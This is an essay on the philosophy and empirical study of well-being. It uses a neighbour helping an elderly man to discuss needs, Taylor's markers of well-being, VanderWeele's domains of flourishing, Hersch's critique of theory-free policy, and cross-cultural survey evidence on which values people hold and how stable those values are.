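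James Griffin uses an example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to argue against putting needs first. A group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment that would improve their health and an extension to their library. The equipment meets a need and the extension only a desire, but the scholars value the extension more. Griffin thinks it would be odd if others were obliged to give them the equipment instead.

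The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the man is short of food while the scholars are presumably healthy enough to use a library. A basic need can go from very urgent to hardly urgent at all as someone gets closer to meeting it.

Even the man who wants to build a monument has to eat to build it. If he is too weak to lift the stones, a meal helps him with the project he cares about most, so he has his own reason to accept it. Once he is strong enough to work, more food may do little for him by his own standards, and he might sell it to buy stone.

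### How much of a condition is enough

Many conditions matter only up to a point. The encyclopedia uses Garrett Thomson's distinction between dispositional needs, which people have in general, and occurrent needs, which they have at a particular time. Everyone has a dispositional need for sleep, but a man who has just slept well has no occurrent need for it and so no reason to want a bed. Gough similarly describes needs as satiable. He also calls them non-substitutable, meaning roughly that more of one does not make up for a lack of another, so Ruth can't compensate Martin for a cold flat by bringing him extra dinners.

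Invented numbers show how this affects her choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that music is at the centre of Martin's life, a 30% chance that it is family and a 20% chance that it is faith. Physiotherapy would bring him four units of fulfillment in any of these cases. Weekly lifts to the choir would bring six units if it is music and none otherwise. The average gain from the lifts is then

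0.5 × 6 = 3 units,

so physiotherapy is the better choice. If Ruth learns more and becomes 80% sure that it is music, the average gain from the lifts rises to 4.8 units and she should offer those instead. The two options are equally good when the probability of music is two-thirds.

Suppose the hip has mostly healed and further treatment would add only one unit. The lifts would then be better if the probability of music were greater than one in six. Real helpers can't measure fulfillment this precisely, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Providing a condition is a better choice the less the helper knows about what the person values and the more the person lacks that condition.

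### Achieving things in poor health

Some people fulfill their values with much less health than others would think necessary. After an operation in 1941 left Henri Matisse largely confined to a bed or a wheelchair, he made pictures from painted and cut paper, and many people rank them among his best work. Someone who looked only at his physical condition would have badly underestimated how well his work was going.

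Matisse could adapt because his value was abstract enough that he could fulfill it in another way, and because he had assistants. A dancer who cares only about dancing may have no substitute, and not everyone has help. So how much a condition matters to a person depends on how they fulfill their values and who can help them. Ruth cannot work out either from the fact that health is generally useful.

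Health is also hard to define in a way that makes it a condition for every other value. Wisniewski discusses Christopher Boorse's theory, which defines health as normal species functioning, judged by what is statistically typical for people of the same age and sex. Elselijn Kingma objected that choosing the comparison group already involves a value judgment, since a damaged liver is typical among heavy drinkers. It is more useful for a helper to ask what someone can still do. Martin's hip may be normal for a man his age and still not be good enough for him to climb the steps of the rehearsal hall.

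Scanlon imagines a woman with a diseased internal organ who dies in an accident before the disease has affected her experience or anything she was trying to do. Her health was worse than she thought, but he doubts that her life was any worse. If he is right, health may matter to well-being only through its effects on other things. A doctor who found the disease would still have had good reason to treat it, because nobody could have foreseen the accident.

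### Needing something without valuing it

A person may not value something that their other values depend on. Most people never think about their kidneys and have no feelings about them, but they would lose a great deal if their kidneys failed. Martin could have the same attitude to his hip. He might not care about exercise or regard his health as part of how his life is going, but still need the hip for singing. On Tiberius's theory, treating the hip would then benefit him only by helping him fulfill his values.

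Philosophers disagree about whether all needs matter only because of the ends they serve. Brian Barry thought they do, because to say that someone needs something is always to say that they need it for some end. He concluded that the only interesting questions are about the ends. David Wiggins disagreed about needs for things that people must have to avoid harm. The encyclopedia remarks that it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for, because anyone who knows what a baby is already knows the answer.

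A helper who relies on Tiberius's theory is closer to Barry than to Wiggins. The difference is usually small, since so many ends require food, safety and health. It matters when a person has no ends that the condition would serve. If Martin has stopped caring about anything, repairing his hip will not give him a reason to leave the flat until he begins to care about something again. Wiggins could say that Martin needs the treatment anyway.

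It also affects what Ruth should say. If she tells Martin that exercise is good for him, she may be appealing to something he doesn't care about. She would probably do better to mention the stairs at the rehearsal hall.

### Using up a condition

People often give up some of a condition, such as health or safety, for what it makes possible. Martin might climb the stairs to sing even though his hip will ache for two days. The surgeon who prefers war zones gives up some safety for her work. If health and safety matter largely because of what people can do with them, it would be strange to advise someone to preserve them and never use them, like saving money all one's life without buying anything.

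This makes it harder to say what is wrong in the anorexia case, since a person with anorexia also gives up health for something she values. But Martin's two days of pain mostly spare the other things he values, and he gets an evening of singing in return. Someone who starves herself endangers everything else she cares about for a goal that may never satisfy her. A helper therefore has to consider all of a person's values when comparing what they gain and lose, and can't object just because their health gets worse.

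A sacrifice can also be reasonable when it does not increase a person's well-being. Scanlon gives the example of someone who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organizer, although this may leave them worse off overall. If they need help to do this, he thinks their friends or family may have reason to give it anyway, depending on the relationship. So an organizer's sister might lend her money for rent while believing that a safer job would be better for her.

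Conditions can also conflict with each other. Martin would be safer in a supervised flat, but he would have less control over when he went out and who came in. Almost any life requires some security and some freedom, but Ruth can't tell from that alone how much of one he should give up for the other.

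## What different theories of well-being agree on

Ruth might be able to use a theory of well-being to work out how much safety Martin should give up for control over his own front door, but philosophers do not agree on a theory. Some have therefore asked how far a helper can get without choosing one. They suspect the rival theories imply that much the same things are good for people, and differ mainly in their explanations of why.

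The philosopher Tim Taylor develops this idea in the opening chapter of *Well-Being in Contemporary Society* (2015), a collection edited by Søraker, van der Rijt and colleagues. Borrowing from Roger Crisp, he separates the question of which things make a life go well from the question of why those things are good for people. Aristotelians think people live well by developing and using their human capacities, so they reject the hedonist's explanation of why anything is good. But a hedonist can still agree that people should develop their abilities, because doing so usually brings deep and lasting pleasure.

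### Markers of well-being

Taylor wants to help governments that measure well-being. If a government relies on one theory, everyone who rejects that theory can object. If it collects a bit of everything, as the UK's statistics office did with 41 different measures, it has no principled reason for its choices. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, proposes that governments measure what he calls markers. Something is a marker if every mainstream theory accepts that it does at least one of these things:

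- It constitutes well-being, wholly or in part.
- It reliably produces well-being.
- It reliably indicates well-being.

The theories don't have to agree on which. Taylor counts a theory as mainstream if it is widely held and academics have had time to test it in debate. Five theories qualify: hedonism, life-satisfaction theories, desire theories, objective list theories and modern versions of Aristotle's view. By "reliably" he means most of the time and in a variety of contexts, and he leaves the rest to common sense. A marker must also work for individuals, which rules out GDP, because living in a rich country does little by itself for any particular person.

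Taylor uses three criteria to choose markers. The most important is how strong a case a candidate has under each theory, and it helps if many theories count it as a constituent of well-being. A candidate should also fit what people ordinarily believe about well-being. Once some markers are secure, it counts in a new candidate's favour if there is evidence that it correlates with them.

Taylor applies these criteria in stages to reach a list of nine items. He starts with happiness and health. He then adds life satisfaction, success in realizing central goals and values, supportive personal relationships, and personal development. Last, he adds leisure, adequate income or resources, and rewarding employment. He considers the list provisional and thinks there is a case for adding autonomy and self-respect.

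Success in realizing one's values is only one of nine markers here, whereas for Tiberius it is nearly all of well-being. Taylor admits that this marker fits hedonism and Aristotelian theories less well than the others. Someone can achieve a goal after years of unhappy struggle and without developing many abilities.

### Health in five theories

Health, in which Taylor includes mental health and adequate nutrition, shows how one good can have a place in every theory.

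| Theory | What well-being consists in | How health counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure or happiness, and freedom from pain | Illness causes pain and distress, so health produces well-being; the misery of depression is itself part of low well-being |
| Life-satisfaction theory | A positive attitude to one's own life | Poor health is a major source of dissatisfaction, although some people adapt to it |
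| Desire theory | Getting what one wants, or would want if well informed | Most people want health, and it helps them get other things they want |
| Objective list theory | Having certain goods | Many lists include health as a good in itself |
| Aristotelian theory | Developing and using human capacities | Health is part of flourishing or necessary for it |

So Ruth can drive Martin to the physiotherapist without choosing between the theories. Suppose the drive has a 90% chance of doing him some good if hedonism is true, 95% if a desire theory is true and 98% if an objective list theory is true. The overall chance is between 90% and 98% however she divides her confidence among the three.

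The theories disagree, however, about whether it would be good for Martin to be told, falsely, that his voice is as good as ever. The lie might have an 80% chance of doing him good under hedonism, but only a 20% chance under a desire theory, because he wants to sing well, not just to believe that he does. Under a list theory that includes knowledge, the chance might be 5%. The overall chance could then be anything from 5% to 80%, so Ruth would have to take a view on what well-being is.

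The theories agree that health is good for people but disagree about how much it matters compared with other things. If Martin's voice is failing, choir rehearsals may be hard work and sometimes embarrassing, while an evening of cards would be fun. A hedonist might recommend the cards and an Aristotelian the choir, although both accept happiness and personal development as markers of well-being.

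Taylor also admits in his chapter that the theories disagree in places. Some Aristotelians would see no benefit in the pleasure of loafing around. Most desire theorists think a person benefits when a well-informed desire is fulfilled without their knowledge, but hedonists deny this. He argues that such cases matter little to governments, which must rely on generalizations, but he warns against applying those generalizations to individuals who may be different. If a vaccine benefits nearly everyone, a government has good reason to buy it, but not to force it on the few people it would not benefit. A neighbour always deals with one individual, so she can use a marker of well-being only as a starting assumption, just as she uses the common values.

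The agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the theories are not independent of each other. Philosophers test their theories against ordinary judgments about which lives go well, and they revise theories that give strange results. A theory that implied health or friendship had no value would probably never have become mainstream. If common sense is wrong about some good, most of the five theories are probably wrong about it too.

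### VanderWeele's domains of flourishing

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gets a similar list by considering what people want. VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, suggests two tests for the areas of life that surveys of flourishing should cover. People must generally see the area as an end in itself, and nearly everyone must desire it. He thinks five domains pass:

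- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships

Financial and material stability fails the first test because people generally want it for the sake of other things. VanderWeele includes it as a sixth domain in a second version of his measure because it helps people keep what they have in the other five. Taylor can treat income as a full marker because he doesn't require markers to be ends in themselves.

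VanderWeele hopes the five domains will provide common ground, whatever else people think flourishing includes. A religious person, for example, would almost certainly add communion with God. But he uses "flourishing" to mean a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, which is broader than how well the life goes for that person. He points out that someone could be satisfied with life yet utterly depraved.

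The difference matters for virtue, as it did for Korva, Heathwood's meat-loving student. A helper who treated virtue as part of well-being might improve someone's character without noticing that this made them worse off.

The list doesn't settle how much each domain matters, either. VanderWeele proposes two survey questions for each domain and adds up the scores, because he sees no clear way to weight them. A healthy man with no friends could therefore get the same total as a sick man with many. VanderWeele accepts that equal weighting is not entirely adequate and notes, for example, that money may matter more to people below the poverty line.

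*Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, which uses data from 22 countries, quotes a newer definition from his framework, in which flourishing also covers the contexts a person lives in. *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a review of six theoretical frameworks, reports that psychologists agree on positive emotion, meaningful engagement and good relationships as domains of flourishing, but still disagree about virtue, moral functioning and physical health.

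The disagreement about physical health is surprising, since Taylor considers health one of the two most secure markers. VanderWeele suggests that researchers may leave health out of psychological measures so that they can study how psychological states affect it. If so, they disagree about what to put in a questionnaire, not about whether health is good for people.

### Letting people decide for themselves

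A helper can also avoid choosing a theory by relying on the person's own view of what is good for them. In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) defend a version of this for governments, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that respect for persons rules out basing policy on any particular view of well-being, even a subjective one. In their view, policy should promote what its beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

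More precisely, governments should promote people's "personal welfare values", the values they see as bearing on their own well-being, rather than their mere preferences. The view is subjectivist only about how to make policy and leaves open what well-being is. If Martin believes that a good life for him means serving God, Ruth could follow the same principle by helping him get to church, even if she is not religious.

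In an earlier working paper, *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), Haybron and Tiberius conceded that there is no canonical way to find out what people value and that the answer will often be partly indeterminate. They still recommended including subjective well-being among the main measures, because so many people value it so deeply.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, uses people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. Gil Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, sets out the three assumptions on which this depends:

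1. People have true beliefs about the alternatives open to them.
2. They are competent judges of what would benefit them.
3. They are choosing with their own well-being in mind.

Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being, rather than a theory, to tell when these assumptions hold. Suppose Martin turns down a lift to the choir. He may not know that the choir now rehearses on the ground floor, in which case the first assumption fails. If he is depressed, he may be a poor judge of whether he would enjoy going. Or he may want to go but not want to trouble Ruth. In any of these cases, his refusal is weak evidence that staying at home is better for him.

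In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, Hausman (2022) observes that findings in behavioural economics undermine the old practice of simply deferring to people's preferences. That makes it more important to check the three assumptions.

According to Hersch, Sam Wren-Lewis argues that the state should treat psychological well-being as a primary good, like those on Rawls's list, because people need it to pursue their own aims. If Martin is depressed, this would give Ruth a reason to help him with his depression before she knows whether he would rather sing or pray. In a separate paper, Wren-Lewis argues that how people feel and function psychologically is usually a good indicator of their overall well-being, though not in every context.

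### Hersch's objections

Hersch thinks all these proposals fail. A theory-free account would have to cover well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and avoid relying on any substantive theory of well-being. In his view, nobody has managed all three. For example, Wren-Lewis's argument about primary goods covers only psychological well-being, although Hersch allows that Wren-Lewis may not have intended it to cover more.

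Hersch's main argument against Haybron and Tiberius is a dilemma. Haybron and Tiberius point out that the major theories of well-being agree about what matters most for most people. Hersch replies that if policy keeps to those matters, any of the theories would give the right answer, so nobody needs pragmatic subjectivism. If policy goes beyond them, people's values are more likely to be mistaken, and pragmatic subjectivism has no standard for telling when they are. Haybron and Tiberius say that people's values tend not to be radically mistaken, but Hersch asks how they could know this without a theory of well-being.

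Hersch also asks how to distinguish personal welfare values from other values. Martin may care a great deal about his daughter's career, but it is hard to say whether he sees her success as part of his own good or wants it purely for her sake. Haybron and Tiberius treat this as a practical question for another occasion. Hersch replies that they have to answer it before they can say which values are evidence of well-being.

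Another problem is that Hausman's platitudes do not settle which measure a government should follow when choices and happiness support different policies. Hersch (2015), in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?*, argues that the platitudes do not single out choices as the best evidence of well-being and can just as easily support measures of happiness or of what people are able to do.

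Hersch gives two examples in which measures of well-being give different results. Richard Easterlin claimed that income and happiness diverge, though other economists dispute this. Daniel Kahneman found that patients' experience of pain during a colonoscopy differed from their memory of it. Knowing that experience and memory are both usually good evidence of well-being would not help a doctor choose between a procedure that hurts less and one that patients remember as less painful.

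Hersch also objects that Taylor's markers include indicators. If an indicator is correlated with well-being but has no causal connection with it, the correlation may break down once a policy targets the indicator. Ruth may have been treating Martin's Thursday outings as a sign that he is doing well. If she pesters him until he goes out every Thursday just to keep her quiet, she will no longer learn much about how he is from his outings.

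Hersch proposes a compromise among the theories. For policy purposes, he treats well-being as endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences of things that are really happening and that the person approves of. He takes experience from hedonism and other mental-state theories, endorsement from desire theories, and reality from objective list theories. He claims only that this definition is useful for choosing measures, not that it is what well-being really is. He also says no existing measure is the best way to put it into practice.

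The compromise probably would not satisfy all sides. Rawls's mathematician really does count blades of grass, experiences himself doing it and approves. An objective list theorist could accept all this and still deny that the counting is good for him. Hersch's account requires only that the thing be real, but most objective list theorists care which real things a person has.

### What a helper can do without a theory

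Redundancy matters less to a helper than to a philosopher defending a new account. If all the theories imply that Ruth should help with Martin's hip, she can do without pragmatic subjectivism and still avoid choosing a theory, as she hoped. It is also useful to know where the theories agree, because a hedonist who has never considered the alternatives cannot tell which of his conclusions would still hold if hedonism were false.

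This reply works only while Ruth's options don't compete. Hersch points out that a health minister can often do without an account of overall well-being, but a prime minister dividing money between health and education cannot. Ruth has one free evening a week, so her position is similar to the prime minister's. If she has to choose between physiotherapy and the choir, knowing that both are good according to every theory isn't enough. She could look for an option that serves several goods at once, such as a choir that meets somewhere without stairs, or ask Martin which matters more to him.

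Hersch's demand for a standard of error is harder to meet, but the theories provide part of one. Taylor notes that desire theorists usually accept that if someone gets what they wanted and is unhappy with it, the result may not have been good for them. Hedonists would agree, and so would Aristotelians who think that beneficial activities must be enjoyable. On several theories, disappointment is therefore a sign of error. If Martin insists on going back to the choir and comes home miserable week after week, Ruth has some reason to think he was wrong about it.

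This test cannot catch every mistake. It works only after the event, and people can get used to bad circumstances and stop feeling disappointed. Hersch could also object that the test still relies on a theory of well-being. But it uses something that rival theories share, so no one has to choose between them. Hersch's own compromise relies on the theories in a similar way, and he introduces it using Taylor's idea of markers, so the two are closer than the title of his paper suggests.

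Haybron and Tiberius can reply differently, because much of their case rests on respect. Even if Ruth could not tell whether Martin is right about his own good, she might still owe him help on his terms. Respect is a good reason to defer to him, but it is not evidence that deferring will make his life go better.

Taylor anticipated the objection about indicators, and advises against targeting something that merely indicates well-being. He imagines researchers finding that people who smile a lot tend to have high well-being, although smiling does not cause it. Smiling would then be useful to measure, but giving people drugs that made their faces smile would be absurd.

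This advice can be hard to follow without a theory, because the theories disagree about which markers are mere indicators. A hedonist thinks well-being consists in happiness, while a desire theorist may see happiness largely as a sign that people are getting what they want. Taylor concedes that his approach does not separate constituents from indicators, but he thinks wider agreement is worth this drawback. Ruth can partly avoid the problem by working on things that every theory counts as at least a cause of well-being, such as Martin's hip, and using his mood as one check on whether the help is working.

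### Knowing why something helps

Even if everyone agreed on what is good for people, a helper would still have to know how to bring it about. VanderWeele identifies family, work, education and religious community as four common pathways to flourishing. He leaves out studies that survey people only once, because they cannot show, for example, whether marriage makes people happy or happy people are more likely to marry.

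Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* that this evidence still isn't enough to justify policies. They use "theory" to mean clear concepts and an understanding of causal mechanisms. They aren't asking for more traditional philosophy of well-being, which they think is too abstract for policy. So a helper could accept their criticism without settling the debate about the nature of well-being.

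The career of the basketball player LeBron James has been used to question the link between education and meaning in life. He went straight into professional basketball, and by his own account winning a championship mattered most to him, so a university degree might only have delayed him. Education could give people meaning by opening up careers, helping them understand the world, or letting them practise something they love, and each explanation would support a different policy.

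Fabian and colleagues cite research showing that people in marriages they consider poor are much less satisfied with their lives than single people. Other research suggests that people who regard their spouse as a friend are more likely to be satisfied. If the benefit of marriage comes from companionship, state-funded marriage counselling, which VanderWeele recommends, might prolong some marriages that would be better ended.

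Religion, too, may help people mainly by giving them a community, which they might also find in a football club. Its effects also vary from person to person. One review found that gay people who attended religious services were more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. This is a reason not to assume that Joe, the gay evangelical in Tiberius's example, benefits from going to church just because most churchgoers seem to.

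A policy can also change how people behave, so that a previously observed relationship no longer holds. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A positive attitude may well go with doing better in life, but Fabian and colleagues describe how compulsory training in positive attitudes further demoralized people who had been unemployed for a long time and made them more cynical about the system.

VanderWeele can reply that he never claimed everyone needs all four pathways. He has also worked on the mechanisms, and Fabian and colleagues acknowledge his later research on what gives people meaning in life. They welcome DeYoung and Tiberius's work connecting values, personality and subjective well-being. But researchers who do this kind of work accept Fabian and colleagues' main point, that researchers need to explain the correlations as well as find them.

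Fabian and colleagues think governments can act without waiting for an explanation when the mechanism is already fairly well understood, when delay would be very harmful, or when the alternative, often doing nothing, is worse. Ruth understands well enough how a better hip would help Martin climb stairs. She doesn't know whether the choir would help him through the singing, the company or getting out of the flat. If it is the company, the card game might do just as well. She could drive him to one rehearsal and see whether he talks on the way home about the music or the people.

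## Evidence on how common, how stable and how predictive these values are

Ruth might learn more about Martin from one drive to a rehearsal than from any survey. Until then, she depends on the general claims that almost everyone holds the common values, that people keep them, and that knowing this helps her judge correctly what is good for him. Psychologists, economists and doctors have gathered evidence on these claims, though usually for other purposes, such as comparing cultures or deciding how to treat unconscious patients.

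### Valuing something and ranking it high

Tiberius's argument requires only that almost everyone values health, friendship and security, even if many people don't rank them near the top. A man who ranks security ninth out of ten values can still be worse off with a broken lock. Rankings matter when a helper has to choose between two goods, as Ruth does with one free evening, but she can't learn from a ranking alone whether people care a little about the values they rank last or not at all.

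In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared value rankings using data from 63 nations. Respondents rated more than fifty values as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi sorted 45 of these values into ten types and averaged the ratings. They had adult samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. They describe the adult samples as representative or nearly so, but some covered only part of a nation. The Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample was 249 employed white people in Midrand.

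| Type of value | Average rating, adults | Rank, adults | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one) | 4.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 4.42 | 2–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | 4.42 | 2–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
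| Achievement | 3.85 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism (pleasure and enjoying life) | 3.73 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 3.08 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Security therefore ranks fourth or fifth, although among the adults its rating did not differ significantly from those of the two types just above it. Pleasure, which Tiberius counts as a common value, ranks seventh in all three groups, and Schwartz and Bardi say people agree rather little on its importance. Still, its rating of 3.73 is well above "not important", and even power, which ranks last, has a positive average. The ratings therefore give some support to the claim that most people care about pleasure, but none to the claim that most people put it first.

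The table supports Tiberius's examples less directly than it seems to. The questionnaire included "healthy" and "true friendship", but Schwartz and Bardi left both out of their averages because the terms did not mean the same thing in every culture. Their category of security consists of family security, national security, social order, cleanliness and returning favours. A person could rate all of these highly without thinking about their savings or the safety of their home.

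Benevolence, the value in the table closest to friendship, covers being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. These are mostly ways of treating other people well. If people rate helping those around them highest, a helper who only gives may be overlooking that value in the person they help. Instead of bringing Martin a casserole, Ruth might do him more good by asking him to take in her parcels or to teach the child downstairs to read music.

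### Averages and individuals

People in different nations rank these values in a surprisingly similar order. For each of 13 adult samples, Schwartz and Bardi correlated the ratings with the average of the other samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings followed exactly the same pattern, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.92, ranging from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans. Teachers and students gave similar results in most regions.

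Africa was the main exception. The average correlation with the general pattern was 0.80 for teachers in five African nations and 0.73 for students in six. In all the black African samples, people on average rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that this comes from growing up in large households with little privacy, where people have to follow shared rules to get along. Some of these respondents also seem to have had trouble with the questionnaire, in which people use numbers to rate abstract words.

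Smaller differences can matter to a helper too. Teachers in Singapore rated security highest, while students at five American universities ranked it sixth and achievement second. A helper who moved between the two countries would still be right to assume that people care about security, but might misjudge how much they would give up for it.

These correlations compare group averages, so they can't show that the individuals in a group agree. The average rating for security is 4 if a hundred people all rate it 4, but also if fifty rate it 7 and fifty rate it 1. In the second case, a helper who relied on the average would be wrong about everyone. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at agreement within countries as well as between them. They used three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement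 across countries. Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence had both high importance and high consensus.

Relatedness is close to friendship and family ties, so this is probably the best evidence from the value surveys for one of Tiberius's examples. Security and health are not among the three. Fischer and Schwartz also found that only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a culture but not across cultures. Knowing where Martin grew up might therefore help Ruth guess how much he minds breaking a rule, but it would be less help in guessing whether he wants friends.

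People may rate a value highly because they think they ought to. Schwartz and Bardi give two reasons to think this is not a serious problem. People's ratings predict some of what they do, including how they vote and which medical specialty they choose. And in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favourably were no more likely than others to report that values were important to them. This second finding is more reassuring about differences between individuals than about a whole population that has learned to profess the same thing, because in that case researchers would have no difference to detect.

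Schwartz and Bardi propose that this consensus exists because parents, teachers and leaders encourage the values that keep groups working. In their view, benevolence comes first because families and other close groups would fall apart without it, and power comes last because people who pursue it often harm others. They add that people tend to resist priorities that clash with human nature, and that groups must let their members satisfy some of their own desires. Even so, if they are right, a value may be common partly because holding it benefits other people. On Tiberius's theory, the value would still have to suit the person who holds it, and the surveys did not test this. For example, a daughter who has learned to put her family first may rate loyalty at 7 and still find it exhausting.

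### What people mention without prompting

Researchers can also let people name their own values instead of asking them to rate a list. In 2021, Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies which aspects of their lives they currently found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying. Coders sorted the answers into 20 topics, and family was the most common in 14 of the 17 economies. About half or more of respondents mentioned it in Australia, New Zealand, Greece and the United States.

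The share of people who mentioned each topic varied widely between countries, but this is weak evidence against the claim that almost everyone values the same things. Health ranged from 48% in Spain, where it came first, to 6% in Taiwan, and work ranged from 43% in Italy to 6% in South Korea. These figures understate how many people value each thing, because people were answering a short question, often on the telephone, and typically named only a few things. In South Korea and Japan, at least half gave a single topic. In the United States, 23% gave no usable answer, compared with 1% in Spain. This is why Pew Research Center reports each topic's rank as well as its percentage. Material well-being, for example, came first in South Korea with 19% and second in Spain with 42%.

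The percentages are therefore better evidence of what comes to mind than of what people value. Health may come to mind mainly when something threatens it. One American woman in the survey mentioned her life and health because she had survived cancer, and older people were more likely than younger ones to mention health. People are especially likely to leave out things their other values depend on, such as working kidneys, when they already have them.

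The wording of Pew's question also matters for anyone who wants to help. Pew asked what people *currently* found satisfying, so people may leave out things they value but lack. A lonely man who wants friends more than anything has no reason to mention them. If an interviewer had rung Martin in the winter, he might have mentioned his daughter but not singing, and Ruth would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the transcript.

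### What people would choose to have more of

Economists usually prefer choices to ratings, because choosing means giving something up. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a working paper that later appeared in the *American Economic Review*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) used hypothetical choices to compare aspects of well-being. They collected 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, and used 113 of them in choices about a person's own life. They showed American internet users pairs of lives that differed in two to six of these aspects. For example, one life might offer much better health and the other somewhat more financial security. Each respondent made eleven such choices about their own life, and others about national policy. The main analysis used 4,608 people, a varied but unrepresentative sample of American adults.

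The overall well-being of respondents and their families carried the most weight. The happiness of their families came second and health third, followed by being a good person and living by one's own values. Financial security was sixth, mental health seventh, and a sense of security about life and the future eighth. So family, health and security, which ordinary lists of common values include, ranked near the top of more than a hundred items, while how happy people feel ranked only 39th.

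Power over other people, social status, a higher income than others and fame after death ranked near the bottom. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have, since other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. This is less of a problem for Tiberius than for an economist predicting behaviour, because someone who wants to be rid of a desire for status may not fully value status in her sense. But it is another reason to be careful with the high scores of respectable things like family.

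Their numbers are marginal, meaning they measure how much people want an *increase* in something, not how much it matters to them overall. Physical security came 21st, below having enough time and money, presumably because most of the respondents already felt safe. If they had lived on a street with weekly break-ins, it might have come first. So it is risky to read a low score as a lack of interest. The happiness of one's friends came below 74 other aspects, but a person may love her friends and think they are doing fine.

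*Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* found a similar pattern among older people in Flanders, who rated descriptions of imaginary lives. Raising an imaginary person's income from €1,500 to €2,700 added about one point on an eleven-point satisfaction scale, but raising it further added little. For health, the biggest gain came from reducing moderately severe problems to non-severe ones, and removing the remaining problems made less difference. Religion was the only dimension with no clear average effect, which is what one would expect if it mattered a great deal to a few respondents and not at all to the rest.

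Benjamin and colleagues pooled everyone's answers because eleven choices per person are far too few to work out individual priorities. Men and women, richer and poorer people, and liberals and conservatives mostly agreed that family, health and security belong at the top, but groups differed widely on some values further down. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among the others. Having many options in life ranked 5th among people over 45 and 35th among younger people, though a helper might guess the reverse.

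*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a later study, looked more closely at individuals, collecting more than a million choices over 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 people, about 300 each. Another version of the paper reports over half a million choices from 896 respondents. Family well-being, financial security and health again carried the most weight. But according to the paper's abstract, people's priorities differed substantially within demographic groups, though not between them.

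This supports the general assumption, but basic demographic facts do little to refine it. Ruth can guess that health matters to Martin because it matters to most people. Knowing that he is a man, a widower or over seventy doesn't improve her guess much. To learn how he differs from other people, she has to find out about him. In the study, respondents' current well-being explained a significant part of the differences in what they wanted, so asking how Martin is doing may also help her find out what he would most like to improve.

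None of this work shows what share of people hold each value. A value's average weight can be high even if one person in ten doesn't care about it, and when only 6% of people answer a question with "health", we can't tell how many would have said they value health if asked directly. The surveys make it reasonable to believe that most people value family, health and some kind of security. Whether "most" means 85% or 99% is still largely a matter of judgement, and the difference matters when a plan depends on several values at once.

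### How stable values are

Psychologists measure stability in two main ways. Mean-level stability is whether a group's average rating of a value stays the same over time. Rank-order stability is whether the people who rated the value higher than others did at the start still do so later.

A group's average rating and the order of its members can each stay stable while the other changes. Suppose three neighbours rate security at 3, 4 and 5. If they rate it at 4, 5 and 6 ten years later, the average has risen by one point but their order is unchanged. If they instead rate it at 5, 4 and 3, the average is unchanged, but the neighbour who cared most about security now cares least.

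As a helper, Ruth needs to know whether Martin will still value friendship at all when her help takes effect. This is slightly different from whether the average rating or people's rank order stays the same. Everyone's rating might fall from 6 to 5, which would clearly change the mean, but they would all still value friendship. The same would be true if the order changed completely among people who all rate it between 5 and 7. So evidence of either kind of change need not undermine her assumption, although a large fall in one person's rating would.

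Comparing age groups is the easiest way to look for change in values, but not the most reliable. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, teachers valued security and tradition more than students did, and stimulation and pleasure less. Schwartz and Bardi explain this partly by age, since older people have more settled roles and more obligations. But the two groups also belong to different generations and have different jobs. The general order of values seems to form early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that the average rankings of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries resembled those of adults. This similarity in averages does not show that each child will keep the same values.

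To measure how stable values are, researchers have to question the same people more than once. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) reports a study that did this with a national sample of New Zealanders over three years. It examined whether people kept their rank relative to one another on each value and whether average scores changed, and found that adults' values were largely stable. Three years is long enough for most of the things a neighbour might do for someone, but too short to show whether that person will feel the same in old age.

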